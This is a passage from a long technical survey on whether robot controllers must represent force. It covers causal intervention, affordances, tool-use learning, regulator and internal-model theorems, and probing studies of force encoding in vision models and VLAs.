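In the worker's record, hard pushes look no riskier than gentle ones. The intervention shows that they are eight times as risky:

P(crack | do(hard)) = P(crack | hard, steel) P(steel) + P(crack | hard, plastic) P(plastic) = 0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

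The worker's pushes were deliberate, but they were not interventions in Woodward's sense, because the lid's material influenced both the push and the chance of a crack. Woodward gives the example of a badly designed drug trial in which the experimenter unknowingly lets the patients' health influence who receives the drug.

Imitation learning has this problem because a policy that learns from silent video of the worker cannot hear the taps. If it copies the pushes in the proportions it saw, it will push hard on half the lids of each kind and crack 45 of the 200, whereas the worker cracked 17. A robot that chooses how hard to push by flipping a coin will learn that hard pushes are dangerous, even if it has no information that there are two kinds of lid. This is a success for the outcome view, but the 40% crack rate for hard pushes holds only for this mixture of lids. If 90% of the next delivery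 is plastic, 72% of hard pushes will crack the lid.

### Whose actions a learner can learn from

Woodward distinguishes three levels of causal understanding. At the lowest, a learner understands that its own action brings about a result, but not that the same relation can hold when it isn't acting. At the second, it understands that the relation also holds when others act, so it can learn by watching them. At the highest, it understands that the relation can hold when nobody acts.

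Woodward follows the work of Michael Tomasello and Josep Call on primates here. They illustrate the highest grade with an ape that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If the ape understood that the shaking made the fruit fall, it should be able to shake the branch itself or pull on a vine. Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astounded to see this, but nobody had run the experiment when Woodward wrote. Woodward places nonhuman primates near the lowest grade because animals seem to transfer little between what they learn by acting and what they learn by watching events they do not control, though he acknowledges that this is controversial.

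A learner at the highest grade also separates the means from the end. At the lowest grade, a learner may know only that a certain movement produces food. A learner that represents the shaking branch as an intermediate step can look for other ways to shake it. In prying, the intermediate step is the load on the lid. A user that represents this load can produce it with a garden spade, while one that has learned only to link a movement with an open lid has to start again. McCormack and colleagues raise this as a doubt about all studies of tool use, since practice and imitation may teach only a direct link between movement and result. They credit the distinction to Woodward's *A Philosopher Looks at Tool Use and Causal Understanding* (2011).

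Robots can draw on all three sources of experience. Reinforcement learning uses the robot's own actions, imitation learning uses people's actions, and a world model can learn from video of events that nobody caused. But a robot can use a source without reaching the corresponding grade. For example, a policy that imitates the worker with the tins learns what the worker did, but not what would have happened if the worker had pushed differently.

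### How far a relation holds

Causal relations also differ in how well they hold when background conditions change. Woodward calls this invariance, which The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* counts among his most important contributions to the study of causation. A relation has little invariance if it depends on many other things staying the same.

The pry bar example gives three rules about what an action changes, each of which holds across a wider range of conditions than the one before. All three predict 600 N at the tip in the original set-up. The table shows what happens when one part of that set-up changes at a time.

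| Rule | Load ten times softer | Fulcrum 15 mm nearer the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand 120 mm puts 600 N on the load | Wrong: 60 N | Wrong: about 1,260 N |
| Pushing with 30 N puts 600 N on the load | Right | Wrong: 285 N |
| The force on the load is the push times the ratio of the lever arms | Right | Right |

Even the lever rule fails if the bar slips off the fulcrum, and it doesn't describe the moment when the load gives way and the bar accelerates.

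Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, builds invariance into a definition of mechanism for robots. Most causal modelling assumes that a scientist has already chosen the variables and knows how to intervene on them. A robot has only motor commands, and a single motor command is rarely a useful intervention on anything. Cohen therefore treats a whole skill, such as picking up an object, as the action. An action a turns one state of the world into another, a process then runs without further interference, and the outcome is the result of the two in order:

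outcome(a) = process ∘ do(a)

Here ∘ means that the process applies to the state the action produces. Cohen's example is a robot that arranges dominoes, chooses one to push, and waits for the rest to fall. If two dominoes stand side by side, the final position of one predicts the final position of the next, even after the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the row. The prediction fails if the robot puts a barrier between the two. Cohen calls such a predictor a mechanism when it still works after many later actions, and holds that an agent needs to know both the predictor and the actions that leave it intact. A clean intervention replaces exactly one mechanism with another.

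This work is theoretical, with no experiments, and assumes that the robot neither acts nor observes while the process runs. That assumption describes most manipulation poorly, but it fits the most dangerous part of prying quite well, because once the load gives way, a splinter can fly off before the policy's next command.

### What handling a tool reveals

Fragaszy and Mangalam defend a more radical form of the outcome view. They work in ecological psychology, the school that James and Eleanor Gibson founded, which holds that animals perceive affordances, the actions that a particular environment makes possible for a particular animal. For example, loamy soil affords walking to a fox but not to a horse, which would sink. In Fragaszy and Mangalam's theory, an animal acts, perceives what it can now do, and acts again, without representing mechanics in between. When it grasps a tool, its body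 and the tool form a "body-plus-object system", and the part it controls shifts from the hand to the working end of the tool.

Fragaszy and Mangalam draw some of their evidence from wielding. A dowel with most of its mass at the far end transfers energy efficiently and suits hammering, while one with its mass near the hand allows precise control of the tip and suits poking. The two may look identical but feel very different, because an object's resistance to turning grows with the square of the distance between its mass and the hand. A 200 g weight hidden 350 mm along the dowel contributes 49 times as much resistance as the same weight 50 mm along. They also cite an experiment in which captive chimpanzees cracked macadamia nuts with a stone. The animals adjusted the height and speed of their strikes in ways that used energy well.

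These findings show that tool users can respond to physical quantities they could not have seen in a picture, but not that they do so without representing those quantities. A brain that estimated the dowel's resistance to turning and used the estimate would produce the same behaviour.

Fragaszy and Mangalam use the theory to reinterpret Povinelli's results. In his trap-table experiments, chimpanzees often chose a rake that would drag food into a gap. The experimenters had made the rakes wider than the gap because one animal was startled when the head of its rake dropped in. Fragaszy and Mangalam argue that this change removed the information a chimpanzee could have used to feel that the surface was broken. In other experiments, chimpanzees had to push a stick through a hole to dislodge food, and many held it by its longer, more comfortable end, which left an end that was too short. Under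 the theory, both failures come from the difficulty of managing a relation between two objects outside the body. Human toddlers show a similar pattern, as they can brush their own hair before they can brush a doll's.

Fragaszy and Mangalam acknowledge that they fitted this interpretation to results they already knew, but it still predicts that chimpanzees will misjudge such gaps by sight until they have handled the parts. When chimpanzees had one tool to place themselves, most raked from the correct side on their first trial. This seems to count against the prediction, unless those animals had already felt similar surfaces.

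Woodward explains the apes' failures differently. He finds it implausible that apes cannot observe weight, since they can learn to tell heavy objects from light ones. But an ape may know weight only as the effort of lifting, which would not help it judge whether one box will support another. Such an ape has, in his phrase, the wrong variables. A robot that knows the load on a pry bar only as torque in its own joints has the same problem.

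### Robots that learn what tools do

Roboticists treat affordances as a function that a machine can learn, which predicts the effect of an action with a given tool. A robot might learn that pulling with a hook brings a puck closer and that pulling with a straight stick usually doesn't. The function can work without representing force, but it tends to need many examples. Three earlier systems that learned from artificial tools, made by joining simple shapes, needed 600, 10,000 and 18,000 examples.

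Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, tested how far outcome knowledge would carry a learner by building the trap tube as a computer game. The agent moved around a grid of 12 by 12 cells, where it could grasp a tool and use it to push food through an exit in the tube. It earned a reward only if it reached the food within 50 steps. The researchers then changed the game in three ways:

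- The perceptual change moved, turned or resized the objects.
- The structural change gave the tool, trap, tube, exit and ground new colours, so that the agent might have to find out by trying which part was the exit.
- The symbolic change gave the tool the appearance of another object but left its behaviour alone.

A standard reinforcement-learning agent did not solve the original game in any of five training runs. With an added reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, the agent solved the game in all five runs, after about 102,000 episodes on average. It then failed every changed version, except where the random changes reproduced the original. When the researchers trained this agent on a mixture of all the changes, it solved 2% of the perceptual versions, none of the structural ones and 40% of the symbolic ones. The 40% may overstate its ability, because the tool could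 swap appearances with itself, which would leave the game unchanged.

This result is weak evidence today about learning agents in general. The network was small, and the researchers thought more computing power might be enough to solve the changed games. The grid also contained no force, mass or friction. The result is still a clear example of an agent that had learned well what its actions changed, but only for one arrangement of one tube.

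*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns which features of a tool matter by testing altered versions of it. The robot starts with a skill it already has, such as pulling a puck with a toy hockey stick. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, suggests features that might matter. Software then produces sticks that each differ from the original in one feature, and the robot tries them in simulation. If changing a feature changes the success rate, the system treats that feature as a cause. It then tries combinations of these features and records the range of values over which the skill still works.

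The shaft's length and diameter, the blade's length and angle, and the mass all mattered for pulling, while the blade's thickness and width made almost no difference. The system judges a new object by reshaping its model of the hockey stick until it resembles the object, then checking whether the resulting values lie within the working ranges. It measures the mass by lifting the object and reading the torque in the robot's joints.

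Akbulut and colleagues measured what share of the suitable tools each method ranked at the top of its list. Their method found 90% for pulling, 40% for scooping sweets out of a bowl, and 67% for choosing a platform from which a four-legged robot could reach a shelf. ChatGPT-5.2, choosing from a picture, found 20% for pulling and none for the other two tasks. Giving it three-dimensional models of the objects did not help. It tended to rank crowbars highly even though they were too heavy for the robot arm to carry.

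This supports the outcome view in one respect, because the robot learned which properties of a tool matter by changing them and observing the results. But it did so in a physics simulator, which contains explicit equations of mechanics, so forces acted in every trial even though force was not on the list of features. The experiment also measured task success, so lifting a single sweet counted as scooping, however hard the spoon pressed on the bowl.

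### Outside the range of experience

The main objection to the outcome view is that knowledge of outcomes fails outside the conditions in which the learner acquired it. The trap-tube agent is an extreme case, and the controller that repeats a familiar pry-bar movement after the load has become stiffer is a more ordinary one.

Defenders can reply that every relation fails somewhere, including the lever rule. Some hold over a wider range of conditions than others, and an engineer can measure that range. Suppose a task tolerates an error of 20%, so the tip must press with between 480 N and 720 N. Moving the hand 120 mm then works for loads with a stiffness between 80,000 and 120,000 N/m. Pushing with 30 N works for any load that can hold the force, but only while the fulcrum is between 12.6 mm and 18.5 mm from the tip. Akbulut and colleagues record working ranges of this kind. Someone who knows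 the range can keep the robot inside it, whether or not the robot has a concept of force.

This is a good reply, but only for the variables that somebody thought to measure. In the tests by Akbulut and colleagues, the vision-language model failed to suggest about 4% of the features that mattered, and the later steps could not recover them. People in a survey named friction as relevant, but the system had to leave it out because estimating friction requires further interaction with the object. Two of 24 judgements were wrong because the simulation lacked physical properties such as the softness of a toy shoe and the mass distribution of a metal spoon.

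Simulation also raises the older problem of whether findings from a model apply to the real thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses scientists who study earthquakes with small models because nobody can move a continental plate. Their findings carry over only if the same causes operate in the model and in the real fault, and a process that the model leaves out may become important at full size. Likewise, if a simulator lets a lid bend but never snap, a robot can run a million interventions without learning anything about splinters.

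### Where the views meet, and what is left

On Woodward's definition, force can be a variable like any other. A robot can intervene on it by commanding a wrench (a combined force and torque), measure it with a sensor, and learn what it changes. The lever rule is then outcome knowledge, and it is also what proponents of the mechanism view mean by representing how force travels along a bar. Woodward likewise describes mechanisms as more detailed knowledge of the same sort.

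The outcome view also has to concede that predicting what an action changes can require more information than an image contains. Cohen's test of a simplified model is that summarising the world after an action must give the same result as summarising it first and then applying the model's version of the action. Suppose the summary is a single image. If a steel lid and a plastic lid produce the same image, the model has to predict the same result for both. If a hard push cracks only one of them, no model built on that summary can be accurate, so the summary has to include something that tells the lids apart.

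The information the controller needs doesn't have to be labeled as force or brittleness. The sound of a tap would be enough, or a record of how far the hand moved during a light test push. Whether such a record represents the hidden property depends partly on how "representation" is defined.

But the choice of variable also affects what the controller can do. A record of how one arm moved during a test push is of little use for a different arm or a longer bar, whereas a stiffness in newtons per metre applies in both cases. The studies here don't settle how general the controller's variables have to be, or whether a learner will find sufficiently general ones by itself. The trap-tube agent failed to generalise, and in the newer system a language model proposed the variables and a simulator supplied the mechanics.

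Safety adds a further difficulty, because some outcomes are too harmful to let a robot learn from them directly. The coin-tossing robot learned about hard pushes by cracking 45 lids, but it can't be allowed to learn how hard it may press on a hand by injuring people. It has to learn from a substitute, such as a simulated hand or a measured force with a limit set in advance, and choosing the substitute takes knowledge of the mechanics that connect it to the injury. Proponents of the outcome view can accept this and still hold that the knowledge may belong to the engineer instead of the controller. Some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that this division has a limit, because a controller that performs well enough must contain a model of what it controls.

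## Whether good control implies an internal model

The oldest result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anything that controls well, including the brain, must build a model. Control engineers and AI researchers have since proved theorems with similar conclusions, though the theorems differ considerably in how they define good control and a model.

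### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby describe a system in some state s and a regulator that responds with an action r. Together, the two determine an outcome z. They define successful regulation as keeping the outcomes as uniform as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome never changes. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action r when the system is in the same state s, so r = h(s) for some mapping h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

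The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that across all states A occurs 60% of the time and B 40%. The entropy of the outcomes is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator produced A more often in that state, so that the overall split became 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without raising the entropy.

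The good regulator theorem uses "model" in a much weaker sense than people usually do. Under its definitions, a press that flattens everything under it is both an optimal regulator and a model of whatever it flattens, because it does the same thing in every state and its outcomes have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, which rules out hidden variables such as force. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

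In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives information at two times and has to carry a memory from the first to the second. For example, a robot might tap a lid and then learn whether it should open the lid quickly or without cracking it. If the best action in either task depends on how likely the lid is to be brittle, the robot has to remember something about that likelihood. Wentworth proves that an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory stores exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given what it has observed. The proof requires the later tasks to be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task. Training rarely makes a network exactly optimal and usually doesn't penalize memory use, so a real controller may store less than this or much more.

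Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, start from machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator, even a thermostat, as having beliefs about its environment. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can occur alongside it and treats that list as what the agent believes. The agent regulates successfully exactly when every list contains only acceptable states. They claim only that the agent *can* be interpreted this way, and they note that a simpler model may describe the same agent better.

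### A controller that finds an unknown force

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and returned to it in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). It applies to a controller that must remove an error completely despite an outside disturbance, even when the machine's properties change slightly. Such a controller needs feedback of the quantity it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a model of how the disturbance behaves over time.

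A mass on a frictionless rail shows what this means:

m x'' = u + d

Here x'' is the acceleration, u is the force the controller applies, and d is a constant load that the controller isn't given. The spring-and-damper rule of impedance control is u = Kp e − Kd x', where e is the target position minus the actual position. When the mass comes to rest, the applied force must cancel the load, so Kp e = −d. With Kp at 1,000 N/m and a load of 20 N pulling away from the target, the mass stops 20 mm short. A stiffer spring reduces this error but never removes it.

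Engineers usually deal with this by adding a term proportional to the accumulated error:

u = Kp e − Kd x' + Ki ∫ e dt

This term keeps changing for as long as there is any error, so the mass can settle only where e = 0. The first two terms are then zero, which leaves

Ki ∫ e dt = −d

The accumulated term is now equal and opposite to the load. With a mass of 2 kg, Kd at 80 N·s/m and Ki at 5,000 N per metre-second, the mass settles at its target in about half a second. The accumulated error is then 0.004 metre-seconds, which corresponds to 20 N. The controller received only positions, from which it can work out velocity, but it now stores the value of an unknown force. It also uses that value, since changing it from 20 N to 30 N would make the mass start to move past its target.

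The model here is very small. A constant load obeys the equation d' = 0, and so does the accumulated term when the error is zero. A different kind of load needs a different model. If the load grows by 10 N every second, the accumulated term can match it only with a permanent error of 2 mm, and removing that error requires a second accumulator. A load that vibrates at a fixed frequency requires an oscillator of the same frequency inside the controller. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives the general rule that the controller must contain all the unstable dynamics of the signal, where "unstable" includes anything that doesn't die away by itself, such as a constant.

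Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of the principle for systems with a finite number of states. He assumes that the whole system settles into perfect regulation from any starting point, that the controller responds to the outside world only when there is an error, and that the two are coupled closely enough for the controller to distinguish the outside world's states. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, but it has to keep matching an outside world that may still be changing. The controller's sequence of states must therefore be a faithful copy of the sequence outside. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) finds one of the assumptions in an earlier version by Hepburn and Wonham hard to motivate.

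The required dynamics don't always have to be in the controller. *Tracking and Regulation*, a set of course notes, explains that a loop needs an accumulating element to reach a fixed target exactly, but the machine itself can provide it. The mass on the rail already has two, because velocity accumulates acceleration and position accumulates velocity. With no load, the spring-and-damper controller therefore reaches its target exactly. The load acts on the mass at the same point as the controller's push, so only the push can cancel it, and the controller therefore needs its own accumulator.

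Conant and Ashby regarded this kind of control as primitive because it responds to a disturbance only after it has caused an error. They compared it with a cow's response to cold, in which one centre in the brain generates heat once the blood has cooled. Normally, though, nerves in the skin detect the cold air first, and the cow warms itself before its blood temperature falls. The mass on the rail has no sensor that works like the skin, so it has to be in the wrong place for a while before its controller can arrive at the 20 N.

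### When the load pushes back

Now suppose a rigid obstacle holds the tool 2 mm short of its target. The accumulated term grows by 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 N every second, while the spring term adds a constant 2 N. Unless something limits the force, the tool presses with 102 N after ten seconds and 602 N after a minute.

The controller's value for the force is correct throughout, because an obstacle pushes back exactly as hard as the tool pushes. The controller's mistake is to treat the force as a load that comes from outside and does not depend on what the controller does, which is the kind of load an accumulator suits. Wonham compares the outside world to an orchestra, and the controller and its machine to "an attentive but passive audience". That comparison fits a hanging weight, but not an obstacle, whose resistance depends on how hard the tool pushes.

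The hazard is greatest when the obstacle gives way. If it gives way after ten seconds, the 2 kg mass starts moving under 102 N, accelerates at 51 m/s², and overshoots its target by nearly 80 mm before the accumulated term has unwound. Without that term, the push at release would be 2 N and the mass would hardly pass its target. A controller can therefore encode the size of a force, use it, and be more dangerous as a result. This is a problem for the simplest form of the mechanism view, because a safe controller would also have to distinguish a weight it should hold up from an obstacle it should stop pushing.

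Impedance control does not accumulate error over time, so with a fixed target its push against an obstacle cannot grow indefinitely. But a learned policy can reintroduce this accumulation even if nobody programmed it. Suppose the policy updates its target 15 times a second, the low-level stiffness is 1,000 N/m, and each new target lies two-thirds of a millimetre beyond the previous one whenever the tool is short of where it should be. If an obstacle holds the tool still, the target advances by 10 mm a second and the push grows by 10 N a second. A policy could easily learn this from demonstrations, since people also tend to push harder on something that won't move.

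### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Two theorems from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, replace perfect regulation with a weaker requirement based on regret, the gap between an agent's performance and that of the best possible agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some of the variables in its environment and makes a decision. Its score depends on the decision and on the environment. Somebody then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide again without retraining.

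Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays low under all interventions in a broad class, and under random mixtures of them, its policy determines an approximate causal model. The model covers every variable that influences the score and shows which variables affect which, and how strongly, although some weak links may be missing. Its errors shrink to zero as the regret does. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret.

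The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take the steel and plastic lids again, and suppose that a hard push scores +1 on steel and −1 on plastic, while a gentle push always scores 0. Let p be the share of plastic lids in the delivery. Somebody tells the agent that, with probability q, they have swapped its lid for a steel one. As q rises, the agent switches from gentle to hard pushes at q = 0.375. The two options must have been equally good at that point, so

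0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × (1 − 2p) = 0, which gives p = 0.8

An observer has learned from the agent's choices alone that 80% of the lids are plastic. Richens and Everitt use the same approach with mixtures of interventions on all the variables to recover the whole network of causes.

This theorem comes closer than the other DeepMind result to supporting the mechanism view, because it covers variables that the agent can't observe. If force influences the score and the agent copes with every change to it, the policy must contain information about what causes the force and what the force does. This holds only if force is one of the variables in the analysis and the agent has proved robust to interventions on it. The theorem also doesn't cover anything that has no influence on the score. If the score counts only the nails that come out, the policy need not contain any information about the dent that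 the pry bar's fulcrum leaves in the worktop.

There are also rare exceptions, in which a variable changes how widely a result varies without changing its average. An agent that maximises its average score can ignore such a variable if the score is proportional to the result. But someone standing near a pry bar would care about it a great deal, because a bar that usually releases gently may occasionally fling a splinter, even if its average release is harmless.

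A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only decisions that do not change the part of the environment that determines the score. Classifying an image is such a decision, but pushing a lid usually isn't, because the push changes the lid's state and the score depends on that state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to actions like pushing a lid, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

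### Agents that can pursue many goals

The later theorem covers agents that change their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *General agents need world models*, studies agents that receive a goal and act over many steps. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem applies if, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

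Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot will press a latch 100 times and can aim either for the latch to open at most r times or for it to open more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" as r increases. If it switches near r = 30, an observer can infer that the latch opens on about 30% of presses. This estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can pursue longer goals. By repeating this for every action and state, the observer can build a simulator of the environment from the agent's choices.

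Relative to an event's probability, this bound is much looser for rare events, and many events that matter for safety are rare. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most 7.5 percentage points. For an event that happens once in 1,000 presses, the maximum error is 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent whose model left out such an event entirely could still satisfy the theorem. Reducing the maximum error to half the event's probability would require goals about 8,900 steps long.

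The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals all concern the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. Given two possible pushes, it would choose the same one whether they succeed 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. The exception depends on the agent's goals rather than how its controller works inside, so the theorem still applies to a VLA that reacts to each new image without explicit planning, if it can reliably carry out long instructions.

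Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their method extracts the model by comparing the agent's choices across many goals. The theorem would also apply to a table that listed the right action for every history and goal, even though the table would calculate nothing.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new tasks. For example, when a tip presses on a springy lid, force and deflection rise together. An agent can predict both perfectly, and use the predictions to achieve any goal, without knowing which one causes the other. That knowledge starts to matter when somebody changes the environment by interfering with one of them, such as by clamping the lid so that it can't bend.

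### What the theorems ask of a robot

The theorems support different kinds of model, and force enters each in a different way.

| Result | What the controller has to achieve | What it must then contain | Whether that includes force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The most uniform outcomes, in the simplest way | A fixed response to each state | No |
| Wentworth | Optimal choices in varied later tasks, with the smallest memory | The probabilities of the system's states | Only if force changes the best action in some task |
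| Wonham | No remaining error, despite a lasting disturbance | A copy of the disturbance's dynamics | Yes, if the disturbance is a force |
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret under a broad class of interventions | A causal model of whatever influences the score | If force is among the variables and influences the score |
| Richens and colleagues | Low failure rates on many goals with several steps | The probabilities of what each action leads to | Only if force is part of the observed state |

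The last row describes a model of outcomes, which a defender of the outcome view could easily accept. Only the internal model principle places the value of a force inside the controller without assuming that the controller observes force or has been tested with changes in force. But that value is only the total load at the point under control. With the pry bar, an accumulator at the hand would hold 30 N, and the theorem does not require the controller to represent the 600 N at the tip.

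Some later writers cite the 2025 theorem without its conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, cites it as establishing that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) more carefully describes a model as capturing selected properties that suit its purpose. A robot's world model could therefore be accurate about where objects go but leave out how hard they press on each other.

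Of the conditions, full observation fits a robot in contact with objects least well. A policy that works from camera images doesn't observe force, and Richens and colleagues write that it isn't clear what an agent must learn about variables it can't observe. Two later papers, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), study agents that act under uncertainty. But no theorem can prove that an agent must know more than its observations and actions reveal.

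The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This is reasonable for a robot that moves boxes between shelves, but not for one that might crack a lid or break a finger, because it can't undo the damage. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible damage, which is what a safety engineer most wants the controller to model. Contact also makes the internal model principle harder to apply. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists the conditions for extending the principle to nonlinear systems, and one is that certain equations have smooth solutions. This condition may not hold for a tool that touches, slips and breaks free, because the force on it can change abruptly.

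Today's robots also fall well short of the competence that the 2025 theorem requires. Many learned policies perform a single task, whereas the theorem needs reliable performance on a whole family of goals. The reflex controller described earlier inserted real pegs in at most 58% of attempts. If a goal required ten such insertions in a row, each with the same chance of success, the robot would achieve it about 0.4% of the time. Its δ would be 0.996 relative to a controller that never fails, and the theorem would allow an error of up to 3.6 in the probability of an event that happens half the time. Since no probability can be wrong by more than 1, the theorem implies nothing about what this robot's network encodes, and finding out whether it encodes force requires looking inside it.

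## What trained robot models encode about force

To probe a network for force, researchers run it on recordings that come with force measurements and save its internal state, a long list of numbers, at each moment. They fit the probe to some of the recordings and test it on others.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w·h + b

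Here h is the internal state, w the weights, b a constant and ŷ the predicted force. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large one could learn to work out the force itself from image information in the state. Its success would then be weak evidence that the network itself encodes force.

The usual score is the explained variance, R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The top sum is the probe's squared error, and the bottom sum is the squared error from always guessing the mean force, ȳ. Suppose a sensor recorded 2, 4, 6 and 12 N. Always guessing the mean of 6 N gives a total squared error of 56. A probe that predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8 N has a total of 18, so its R² is 1 − 18/56 = 0.68, and it explains 68% of the variance. A probe that predicts a quarter of each force has a total of 112.5 and an R² of −1.0, so it does worse than guessing the mean even though its predictions rise and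 fall with the force.

A score just below zero usually means only that the probe found nothing useful, because the formula compares the probe's predictions with the mean of the test recordings, which was not available to the probe. The recordings might not reveal the force, the network might have discarded that information, or the probe might be too simple to find it.

### Models that never trained on force

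Tristram and colleagues probed 13 models, some in several versions. The models included image encoders (which turn a picture into numbers), video encoders (which do the same for a clip), world models that generate video, and VLAs. None took force as an input or predicted it directly.

The force measurements came from two datasets. In Hoi!, a person opened drawers, doors and cabinets with a handheld gripper that measured force, while one camera recorded from the gripper and another from the person's viewpoint. In RH20T, people performed more than 140 tasks by remotely controlling a robot with a force sensor at its wrist. The RH20T test set is almost 80 times larger than the Hoi! test set.

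These models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. The probe applied the same weights to every patch and took the highest result as its estimate of the force, so it could respond to the point of contact without anyone marking it. The researchers trained a separate probe at each of many depths in each network and chose the best one using validation scenes.

They tested three abilities separately. The contact score is the probability that the probe gives a higher force to a random moment of contact (2 N or more) than to a random moment without contact, so 0.5 is chance. The change score is the correlation between predicted and measured force within each episode of contact, which ignores errors of scale. The magnitude score is R² during contact. These are some of the results on RH20T:

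| Model | Contact | Change (r) | Magnitude (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video encoder) | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Wan 2.1 14B (world model) | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| DreamZero (Wan with robot training) | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| DINOv3 (image encoder) | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| π0 (VLA) | 0.74 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| No video, only the typical force for the task | 0.68 | 0.02 | −0.21 |

Every model encodes contact. Contact is easy to encode, since single-image encoders did as well as video models, and even a guess based on the task alone scored 0.68 on RH20T. On Hoi!, with the camera on the gripper, the image encoders scored 0.90 and 0.92.

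The probes predicted the magnitude of force poorly, however. The best result on either dataset was V-JEPA's on Hoi!, again from the gripper's camera, which explained 17% of the variance in contact force (R² = 0.17). From the person's viewpoint, every model had an R² below zero. RH20T includes forces of up to 557 N, but no probe predicted more than 56 N.

The change scores were highest for forceful contacts. In RH20T episodes that peaked above 20 N, V-JEPA and Wan reached a correlation of 0.48, while no model exceeded 0.04 when the peak was below 5 N. But predictions were poor when force produced little movement. In one Hoi! recording, a person kept up a push that peaked at 19.6 N, and no probe predicted more than 7 N. When a robot pressed the button of a power strip with 23.7 N, none of the world models tracked the press, though V-JEPA's probe reached 13.2 N. Tristram and colleagues suspect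 that the probes responded to forward motion. This matters for prying because a stuck lid can bear a large force while hardly moving.

To test whether the probes were too simple, the researchers trained a nonlinear probe with about 4.3 million parameters on the image and video encoders. V-JEPA's R² from the person's viewpoint rose from −0.14 to 0.07, and the others stayed negative. The researchers also corrected each linear probe's output for errors of scale and offset by fitting it to the test data, but no frozen model exceeded an R² of 0.19. This correction brought Wan, DreamZero and another video encoder close to V-JEPA on RH20T, so part of V-JEPA's lead there came from better calibration.

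### Robot training and force labels

Training on robot data did not reliably improve how well models followed changes in force. In three of the study's four pairs of a base model and its robot-trained version, the two versions did about equally well. DreamZero did better than its base model, Wan, on Hoi! (0.46 against 0.35), but not on RH20T.

VLAs did worst. Tristram and colleagues suggest that this is partly because VLAs can learn to imitate a demonstrated motion without representing the force behind it. This is plausible because, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, most policies neither observe nor output how their target positions are converted to torque. The other suggested cause is that VLAs use vision encoders trained to match images with text, which rewards recognising a drawer but not estimating how hard somebody is pulling it.

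Training on force labels improved how well V-JEPA encoded force. The researchers added about 15 million parameters to the network and trained them to predict the forces in RH20T. At the final layer, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured forces rose from 0.19 to 0.33, and R² rose from 0.10 to 0.23. The same probe, unchanged, reached a correlation of 0.21 on Hoi!, compared with 0.03 for the network without the extra training. Only the pattern of force over time transferred. R² on Hoi! was strongly negative because the probe still used the force scale of RH20T, which came from a different sensor on a different machine.

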